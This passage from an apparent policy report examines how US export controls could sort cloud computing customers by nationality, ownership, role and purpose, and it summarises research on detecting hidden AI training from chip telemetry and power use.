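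## Sorting users by nationality, ownership and role

When data centres apply for their first remote access licences, BIS will sort their customers by headquarters and ultimate parent. It could have used other facts, such as a user's citizenship, location or role. A role doesn't indicate a country, and the rest of these facts can point to different countries for the same user. For example, a Chinese citizen who lives and works in Tokyo might administer servers for a robotics company that has its headquarters in Singapore and belongs to a group in Hangzhou.

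In the Carnegie article, Noah Tan asks whether cloud controls should cover all foreign customers or "just Chinese renters". Providers would lose a lot of business under the broader rule, but "Chinese renters" could mean any of four groups.

| Fact about the user | What it says about risk | What a provider can check | Wrongly lets in | Wrongly keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Which state can put pressure on the person or their family | A passport, if the user shows one | A thief with an allied passport | A Chinese student with no ties to the state |
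| Location | Which police and courts can reach the user | An internet address, which the user can disguise | A Beijing company's office in Tokyo | A Canadian visiting Shanghai |
| Headquarters | Which government can give the managers orders | Company registers and office addresses | A firm that moved its head office to Singapore but still takes instructions from Hangzhou | An American group's subsidiary based in Shanghai |
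| Ultimate owner | Who can appoint the managers and demand the results | Shareholder records, where they are open | A firm that a Chinese client controls by contract | A Swedish carmaker with a Chinese parent |
| Role | How much harm the user could do | Permissions the provider grants, but not job titles elsewhere | A "researcher" who works for an army | A small laboratory that nobody has vetted |

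Employers can check citizenship more easily than cloud providers can. An employer sees a new engineer's passport or visa, whereas Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship in June 2026 and shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone. Location is easier to see than citizenship, but it is a poor guide to who benefits from rented computing, since a customer can log in from anywhere.

### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

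For large leases of computing power, the company matters more than the individual user because it keeps the model. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so the Chinese government could require a Hangzhou company to hand over a model that its Tokyo subsidiary had trained. This is the best argument for sorting customers by where they are headquartered and who owns them.

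The Bureau of Industry and Security has applied the same test to chip sales since 17 November 2023. It later cited press reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed.

BIS made the test part of the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, then announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. This led exporters to ask whether the test still applied, and BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A legal note on Mondaq advised companies that had read the 2025 announcement too broadly to reassess their recent sales.

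Suppose the robotics company asks the data centre in Osaka for 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP. The operator looks the company up in Singapore's register and finds that a holding company owns all its shares. It then looks up the holding company's shareholders, and continues until it reaches a company that no other company controls. If that company is in Hangzhou, the operator needs a licence.

The operator must also ask who will use the chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security controls computing supplied "to or for" these companies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises sellers to check the structure and headquarters of end users as well as customers. A company called Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). If Alibaba was only a client, the data centre's owner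 could have checked every Speedmatrix shareholder without finding Alibaba.

The ownership checks BIS requires also cover stakes too small to trigger a licence requirement. Suppose the robotics company's ultimate parent is in Singapore after all, and an investor in Hangzhou holds 30% of the company. The stake alone doesn't make the investor a parent, so the operator can probably sign the lease. But the operator now knows about the investor and should find out whether that investor appoints directors, has extra votes or finances the company, because BIS will ask what the operator knew if it later decides that the investor was in control.

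The test also covers companies that few people would think of as Chinese. Volvo Cars is based in Gothenburg, but Geely, a group based in Hangzhou, owns most of its shares. A data centre outside the United States would need a licence to rent Volvo 800 H100s for work on driver-assistance software, just as it would to rent them to an AI developer in Beijing. BIS could grant the licence, and it has approved sales of the chips themselves. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, puts the number of advanced AI chips approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 at nearly 900,000.

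Kenyon also describes a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to Chinese-controlled companies that look American-owned. A seller that checked only the share register would miss the Chinese control. In Malaysia or Brazil, such a company might pass for an American buyer and avoid needing the new destination licence.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS also restricts named companies, chiefly through the Entity List. A listed company can evade the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies that were at least 50% owned by listed ones. The rule added listed companies' stakes together, so it covered a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. An exporter that knew a company had a listed shareholder, but not how large the stake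 was, had to find out or get a licence.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027, which is also the deadline for renewing the truce. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the two dates. Unless BIS acts again, the 50% rule will take effect again after 10 January 2027.

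The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced chips than it might seem, because a Chinese company's subsidiary already needs a licence under the headquarters test, whether or not BIS has listed its parent. The suspension does leave a gap for blacklisted companies based elsewhere, such as Megaspeed in Singapore. If Megaspeed set up a 70%-owned subsidiary in the Philippines, the headquarters test would not cover it, because its ultimate parent would be in Singapore. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, the blacklisting would not automatically extend to it either. The United States named six related companies individually when it blacklisted Megaspeed in November, and it would have to do the same for any that Megaspeed founded later.

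A fixed ownership percentage is clear but easy to avoid. A listed company with 51% of a subsidiary can sell 2% to a friendly investor and remain in charge. The ultimate-parent test is vaguer, so it is harder to evade but also harder to apply.

### Grading whole countries

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the fullest attempt to sort buyers by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, then created exceptions for those it trusted. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. BIS chose countries whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Countries under US arms embargoes (Country Group D:5)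 and Macau stayed under the existing strict rules, and the rest of the world faced intermediate restrictions.

The default cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP over three years, equal to 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap through an agreement with the United States, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on export controls*. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap.

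Every country in the middle group had the same default cap on chip imports, so Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, could import as many chips as India. BIS said the caps would let these countries develop any model "short of the frontier". But a single company with a country's whole allocation could have finished a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which BIS began to control a model's weights, in about two months.

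A company's tier also depended on where it was headquartered. A Polish bank's subsidiary in Frankfurt could not use the exception for allies because its parent was based in Poland, which was in the middle tier despite belonging to NATO. Buyers in allied countries also had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the allied group enough computing to train a controlled model.

The Biden administration wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Critics thought the caps would do the opposite. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. When the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations,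 according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

The diplomatic objection seems stronger than the one about innovation. The caps would have cost Nvidia sales, but American developers could still buy what they liked at home. Governments in the middle group had to explain to their voters why Washington trusted them less than their neighbours. BIS again sorted by country in November 2026, but it named five countries and cited a specific risk of diversion.

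### Approving organisations one at a time

Under the validated end-user (VEU) programme, which began in 2007, BIS vets an organisation once and then lets suppliers ship it certain goods without a separate licence for each order. In October 2024, BIS opened the programme to data centres in countries where shipments of advanced chips needed a licence, except D:5 countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule split this data-centre status in two. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build in many countries but keep no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one country outside the allied group. Companies based anywhere except a D:5 country or Macau could apply for national status, which covered one country and let a company buy up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years. Both required strong security, with baseline obligations due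 to begin in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The split ended with the rule, but approving data centres is an older idea and does not depend on country caps.

The main advantage of the Validated End-User (VEU) programme is that organisations can earn approval through their own conduct instead of being judged only by their country. A Malaysian operator, for example, can record who enters the building, count its chips and admit inspectors. But the audits favour large companies, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withdraw its approval. In 2025 BIS announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China would lose their VEU status, although both South Korean companies had planned their production around it.

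Approval is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. According to Kenyon, Nvidia lists the Chinese-controlled companies in the CBS report as "preferred" or "elite" partners. These are commercial labels, so a data centre should not treat them as security clearances.

BIS already combines approval with a headquarters test for chip designers. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips it makes for others are controlled AI chips, but it can overcome that presumption more easily if the designer is "authorized" or "approved". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that an authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and agree to supply information for BIS. Since 13 April 2026, it must also have applied for approved status within the past 180 days, so it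 can't remain provisional indefinitely.

BIS could also let cloud customers start work while it considers their applications, but this provisional access would need a low compute quota. In 180 days, a customer with 5,000 H100s could finish a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, before BIS rejected its application.

### Researchers and administrators

A person's role in an organisation shows how much damage they could do. An administrator may be able to read customers' files, create accounts and delete logs, while a student may only be able to submit jobs and collect results. The provider grants these permissions, so it knows them and could check them at every request through the attribute-based access that Kim proposes. It can also require two administrators to approve any change to the logs, whatever their nationality.

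Titles granted by someone else are less useful. A "researcher" may work on crop diseases or for an army institute, and a provider in Jakarta can't easily tell which. Noah Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Automatic approval for researchers would make it easier for such customers to get access.

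### The case against sorting people by nationality

Suppose an engineer from a listed country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing a model, ten times the chance for anyone else. In an industry with 1,000 engineers from listed countries and 50,000 others, one thief would come from the listed countries and five from elsewhere. A citizenship ban would exclude 999 honest engineers and stop one theft in six. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the excluded group is small and nearly everyone in it is honest.

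A person's citizenship can also change when nothing else about them does. For deemed exports, BIS uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats an engineer who was born in China and later became a South Korean citizen as South Korean.

Supporters of nationality checks can reply that intelligence services have more opportunity to recruit their own country's citizens, since a government can threaten an engineer's parents or offer a career at home. The theft of one frontier model might also do more harm than refusing hundreds of job applications. This is a fair reason to vet some people more closely before giving them access to model weights or administrator rights, but a poor reason to stop them from running ordinary computing jobs.

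Nationality restrictions place a heavy burden on allied companies, which often start up foreign sites by sending their own engineers, who know the equipment. Exempting allied citizens would solve most of this problem but would also admit dishonest ones. It would not help a South Korean company with Indian or Chinese staff.

Employers also risk discrimination claims. American law restricts hiring and firing by citizenship or national origin, with an exception for citizenship requirements that a law or regulation imposes. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims after it combined export control checks with checks on whether workers were legally allowed to work. An employer can defend itself by pointing to a clear export rule, but may be tempted to exclude more people than the law requires if the rule is vague. Sorting companies by headquarters avoids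 most of these claims, because it means refusing corporate customers rather than job applicants.

### A South Korean engineer in Texas

Suppose a South Korean company owns a data centre in Texas through an American subsidiary and sends an engineer from Seoul on a temporary work visa to run it. Noah Tan points out that the seller needs no export licence for the data centre's chips, even though the buyer has a foreign parent.

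American law treats the engineer as a foreigner for some purposes and as an American for others. If a supplier shows the engineer controlled chip technology, it makes a deemed export to South Korea. But the supplier needs a licence only if the reason for the control applies to deemed exports. The main controls on advanced chips are imposed for "regional stability", and BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) stated that these controls do not apply to deemed exports. Anti-terrorism controls do apply, so a licence was necessary only for nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria. On that basis, the South Korean engineer and a Chinese colleague may both read the files without a licence. Technology controlled for other reasons, such as a customer's missile drawings, could still need one.

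The same FAQs count anyone in the United States as a "US person" under the rules on supporting restricted activities. The engineer therefore has that status while in Texas, but loses it on returning to Seoul. While it lasts, the engineer may not knowingly help a Chinese military-intelligence body, even with a service that involves no export.

South Korean law depends more on who transfers the technology. The Foreign Trade Act covers transfers of strategic technology out of South Korea, and also transfers from a South Korean national to a foreigner anywhere. A subsidiary incorporated in the United States counts as foreign, so a South Korean engineer may need a permit from Seoul to teach its staff about technology its parent company already owns.

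| What the engineer does in Texas | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on the data centre's chips | No export, under the 2009 opinion | Unclear whether a login counts as a transfer |
| Reads controlled chip technology | Deemed export to South Korea, probably without a licence | No transfer, because the engineer only receives it |
| Emails that technology to the parent in Seoul | Export to South Korea; licence depends on the technology | Probably no transfer abroad |
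| Teaches an Indian colleague the parent's controlled process | Deemed export to India; licence depends on the technology | Transfer to a foreigner; may need a permit |

Kim warns in the Korea Economic Institute paper that one act can create liability in both countries or in neither. Even an afternoon spent teaching the Indian colleague may create liability in both. But neither country clearly requires a licence if the engineer uses 2,000 H100s for six months, enough for a run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

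Kim wants the two governments to state when remote access to computing amounts to a "release" of technology. If they counted every login as a release, each job would depend on the engineer's nationality, and the data centre would face the problem that Anthropic could not solve in June. They could instead set a limit for the South Korean company as a whole and let it choose which engineers use the chips. Nationality checks would then apply only to the few people who can copy model weights or read customers' controlled files.

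## Sorting access by purpose and level of risk

When a Chinese online shop rents 2,000 H100s in Osaka, the data centre needs a licence if the shop uses them to train a chatbot, but not if it uses them to decide which shoes to show each customer. The licence depends entirely on purpose, so somebody has to be able to tell the two uses apart.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what a person will want to see next. An online shop's system uses past clicks and purchases to learn a list of numbers representing each customer and product. When a customer opens the app, the system scores thousands of products against that customer's numbers and shows the highest-scoring ones first. It retrains often because tastes and stock change.

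The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies. The bureau's only stated reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption also fits the aim, stated in the bureau's press release on the rule, of spreading American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes".

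The reason is persuasive for a shop's recommender system, since a model that ranks shoes can't write malicious code and would be of little use to an army. It is weaker for social media, because a recommender system affects how far a false story spreads, and BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the harms it wants to prevent. But a platform could also rank posts on weaker chips, so requiring a licence might not prevent much disinformation from spreading.

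Only companies from D:5 countries and Macau benefit directly from the exemption, because nobody else's computing needs a licence under § 744.24. The beneficiaries are mostly large Chinese retail and social media groups and the data centres that serve them. Several of these groups also develop language models. ByteDance, for example, ranks videos for TikTok and trains chatbots, so an operator can't tell from the company's name whether a lease is exempt.

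Such a company could use the label to avoid the licence requirement. Suppose it rents 2,500 H100s, and exempt chips do not count towards the threshold of about 760. If it describes 1,750 of them as recommender chips, only 750 count, and the data centre needs no licence. Recommender systems are also becoming technically more similar to language models, since some companies now build them from the same kind of neural network.

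To support a claim to the exemption, the operator in Osaka could write the permitted use into the lease and give the shop a separate cluster. The cluster's network logs should show a steady stream of small requests from the shop's app, with more in the evening than before dawn. An auditor could inspect the programs on the machines and compare the requests with the shop's sales, so a tenant secretly training a chatbot would also have to fake customer requests.

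Operators with existing tenants have little time to gather this evidence before the February licensing deadline. Morrison Foerster discusses how that deadline interacts with the exemption. An operator that relies on the exemption without good records risks losing future chip shipments if BIS disagrees that it qualifies.

### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading the customer's data, because it already counts chips and hours for billing. Heim and Egan pointed out in 2023 that each AI chip usually serves one customer at a time, so the count doesn't mix in other customers' work. At that time, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which gave the provider a chance to ask questions.

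The type of cluster is another clue to its purpose. Training a large model requires many chips joined by fast links, while copies of a finished model can run on smaller groups of chips in different places. A training cluster moves huge amounts of data internally but sends little out. A cluster that serves customers sends small replies to many addresses and is often less busy at night. Chips training a model together also tend to perform the same operations at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together.

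Cloud companies already use some of these clues. Heim and Egan note that Amazon's cloud business uses the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers, to look for cryptocurrency mining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against relying on the length of the numbers a chip processes to distinguish training from running a finished model. Chips can run a finished model on short, imprecise numbers, but developers have also trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

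None of these clues shows why the customer wants the result. A model that finds ships in radar images may be for a coastguard or a navy, and the chips draw the same power either way. Heim and Egan concede that providers would find it hard to verify customers' stated purposes. Tan warns that rules based on the content of the work would leave providers to separate ordinary commerce from dangerous training.

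Tan suggests avoiding part of the problem by restricting only chips more powerful than streaming, storage and similar services need. A film service could then rent the chips it needed without explaining what it would use them for. This wouldn't help with the shop in Osaka, because its recommender system runs on the same chips as a chatbot.

### Telling training from other work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether measurements of a chip could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, then trained a classifier to recognise the patterns.

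The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It found 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Training is recognisable partly because the chip has to calculate how to change the model as well as run it, and this extra step takes about twice as much computation as running the model.

Those rates would produce many false alarms in an ordinary cloud, where training may be rare. In the experiment, training made up 62% of the runs. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs and only 100 were training, the classifier would find about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 others, so about three in four alerts would be mistaken. A provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers with hundreds of chips.

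Another weakness of the built-in readings is that whoever runs the machine can falsify them. A tenant usually can't, because the provider controls the underlying system. But to check on the provider, BIS needs a reading that the provider doesn't control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded five seconds at a time.

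In one study, researchers made 930 recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen before. It could detect training largely because the chip briefly goes quiet when it updates the model. However, all the recordings came from a single chip, and using such sensors in practice would require physical access to the machines and probably on-site inspectors.

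A power meter for a whole building would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular pattern in power use that training produces as many chips repeat the same cycle together. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took two readings a second. Nobody has shown that this works as well in a real data centre, where cooling systems and other tenants also affect the power supply.

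These methods would help most with a rule that limits training, such as a threshold for very large runs. They would not show who needs a licence under § 744.24, because BIS controls computing for running models as well as training them. They also would not show who qualifies for the exemption, since a shop's recommender system needs training too.

Research on distinguishing types of model is closer to what the exemption needs. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier tool, WAVE, that identified different families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. But it increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours.

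### Disguised and divided work

A customer that knows about the monitoring can disguise its work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. When they tested it on a family it had not seen, its accuracy averaged about 92%, but fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught 48% to 88% of the work hidden by the most difficult disguise they tried. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might evade it more often.

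Disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, which would stretch a 30-day job to roughly 42 to 98 days. Kimpson and colleagues found that only one of eight disguises defeated their method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, the disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality. That would noticeably raise the bill for a customer using thousands of chips, and a compute quota would make the extra computing harder to get.

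Dividing the work is harder to detect because each part can look ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a provider's apparently unrelated customers may all be working for one organisation, at the same time or in turn. Providers can compare their customer lists, but they first need to know which customers are training models. A classifier that works well on one provider's machines could give other providers that information.

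### Privacy, attestation and audit

The most direct way to check a customer's purpose would be to read its code and data. For the shop in Osaka, that would expose millions of people's purchases to its computing provider and perhaps to a foreign government. An AI developer would have to reveal the methods it spends most to discover. Some providers sell confidential computing, which encrypts the customer's work so that even the provider can't read it. Heim and Egan expected the industry to strongly oppose rules that weakened such privacy, and preferred measures that providers already collect, such as chip-hours.

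Power measurements also carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text. An inspector with a very precise sensor might therefore learn much more than whether a chip was training. A regulator could require slower meters, because the classifier lost little accuracy when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. The building-wide method needs only two readings a second.

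In attestation, the chip helps confirm what ran on it by using a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a record of the software loaded. An auditor could approve the shop's recommender program once, and the signed records would then show that the cluster had run only that program. The auditor would also have to approve updates, which could be a nuisance for a shop that changes its software every week. Attestation is also limited in military cases, because the same approved program could learn to recognise shoes or tanks, depending on the pictures used to train it.

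Attestation works only if the chip is trustworthy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers what an inspector could still learn from an untrustworthy chip by giving it small tasks and measuring delays. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer to respond, so delays can reveal hidden use, but they don't show what the chip is being used for.

An inspector's task is easier if the operator has to declare its work in advance, because the inspector can then test one statement instead of choosing among every possible use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares an operator's declaration with the current its chips draw. If a shop has declared a recommender system but the measurements look like those of a language model, the inspector can ask for an explanation without having read any customer's purchases.

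Auditors can check things that machines cannot measure, such as contracts, emails and who received the finished model. BIS already relies on outside laboratories to test chips under its January rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register. Auditors would not need to be present constantly. If they visited on a random 5% of days, they would have about a 79% chance of visiting at least once while a tenant misused its chips for 30 days. A visit would help only if the auditor could recognise the misuse.

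### Building a risk grade

Purpose is usually too uncertain to decide a case on its own, so a regulator might grade risk by combining it with the amount of computing, the type of model and the user. Kim's Korea Economic Institute paper similarly proposes the strictest checks only for risky combinations of these factors.

The facts used to grade access vary in how easily a provider can check them. A provider can measure computing, and company records often identify the user. It can partly check the type of model from the cluster and the software, but it usually has to rely on the customer's word for the purpose. A sensible rule would be to accept a statement that raises the customer's risk grade but require evidence for one that lowers it, because few companies falsely claim to do military work, while many would falsely claim an ordinary commercial purpose to avoid needing a licence.

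A provider could assign the grade quickly, but it would lose business by grading strictly. Officials have intelligence that providers lack, but they are slower and companies can lobby them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and that Megaspeed's blacklisting stalled for months.

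Dividing the work would be safer. BIS could publish the scale, the provider could enter the facts it measures, and an independent auditor could check a sample. Officials would then decide only high or disputed grades. The provider would find it harder to favour a customer, and an official who overrode the scale would have to record a reason.

Grades should also expire, because over a lease of five to seven years, better training methods will let the same chips produce a far more capable model. Each grade could be reviewed annually, or sooner if the customer adds chips, changes owner or switches to a different kind of work. Grades should sometimes be lowered too, for example once an equally capable open model is available.

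### Four requests

Suppose an operator in Osaka receives four requests in the same week:

- A retailer based in Hangzhou wants 2,000 H100s for a year to run its recommender system.
- A Dutch university wants 4,000 H100s for 90 days to train a language model, which it will publish.
- A South Korean defence contractor wants 64 H100s for ten days to adapt an existing language model so that it can summarise reports from surveillance drones.
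- A start-up registered in Singapore wants 1,000 H100s for six months. It says it is building customer-service software, and its only shareholder is a fund that does not name its investors.

The operator could sort them by ownership, role, purpose or risk.

| Request | Ownership | Role | Purpose | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Licence needed | Ordinary business | Exempt, if it can show the use | High for computing, low for type of model |
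| University | No licence | Light checks for a research body | Light checks for research | High for computing |
| Contractor | No licence | Light checks if already vetted | Strict checks for military work | Low for computing, high for purpose |
| Start-up | Unknown | Fits no clear role | Light checks, if believed | Fairly high for computing, otherwise unknown |

Suppose the regulator turns the last column into a grade by scoring each ingredient from 0 (little concern) to 3 (serious concern). For computing, it gives 0 to a lease that could provide less than 10^23 FLOP, 1 up to 10^24, 2 up to 10^25 and 3 above that. At 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, the retailer's lease could provide 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the university's 1.2 × 10^25, the start-up's 6 × 10^24 and the contractor's 2 × 10^22. The regulator sets the other scores by judgement.

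| Request | Computing | Model | Purpose | User | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| University | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Contractor | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Start-up, given the benefit of the doubt | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Start-up, with 2 for each unknown | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Three very different requests get the same total, so an official could not tell from the total what to check. The retailer has to prove what it will use the computing for, the university should test its model before publishing it, and the contractor needs to show who will receive the result. A regulator would do better to keep the four scores separate and attach a specific check to each high one.

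The start-up's total depends almost entirely on how the regulator scores missing information. If blanks count as zero, the customer the operator knows least about gets the lowest grade, and other customers learn to say little. Scoring each blank as 2 gives the start-up a reason to name its investors. This would be harsh on an honest company whose investors want privacy, but that company can lower its grade by answering.

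Any order of checks will lead to some mistakes. An operator that checks ownership first will delay the retailer's harmless work if it ignores the exemption. It may also accept the start-up because the ownership trail ends at the fund, although § 744.24 would require it to investigate further. It would also approve the university, which plans to give everyone a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

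Starting with role would also favour the university, and would encourage the start-up to call itself a research laboratory. Starting with purpose would be worse, because the contractor would face the strictest checks for being honest about its military work, while the start-up would face the lightest for stating a routine purpose.

If the operator looks first at the amount of computing, it will examine the retailer, the university and the start-up, and let the contractor through. Letting the contractor through may be right if it is a vetted South Korean company. But a Chinese arms maker could make the same request, and its 64 chips would be about a twelfth of the threshold in § 744.24. Small military jobs therefore need a separate check on the user, however the operator ranks the large ones.

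Trusting the wrong customer can do more harm than delaying a legitimate one. A two-week review only delays the university, but if the start-up turns out to be working for a Chinese military laboratory, nobody can recover the model it has already downloaded. The operator should therefore be more willing to delay a large customer than to trust an unproven purpose.

The operator could offer the start-up 100 H100s for the first month, enough for about 10^23 FLOP, while it asks the fund to name its investors. An honest company could start building its software with those chips, and the operator could add the other 900 once it had the names.
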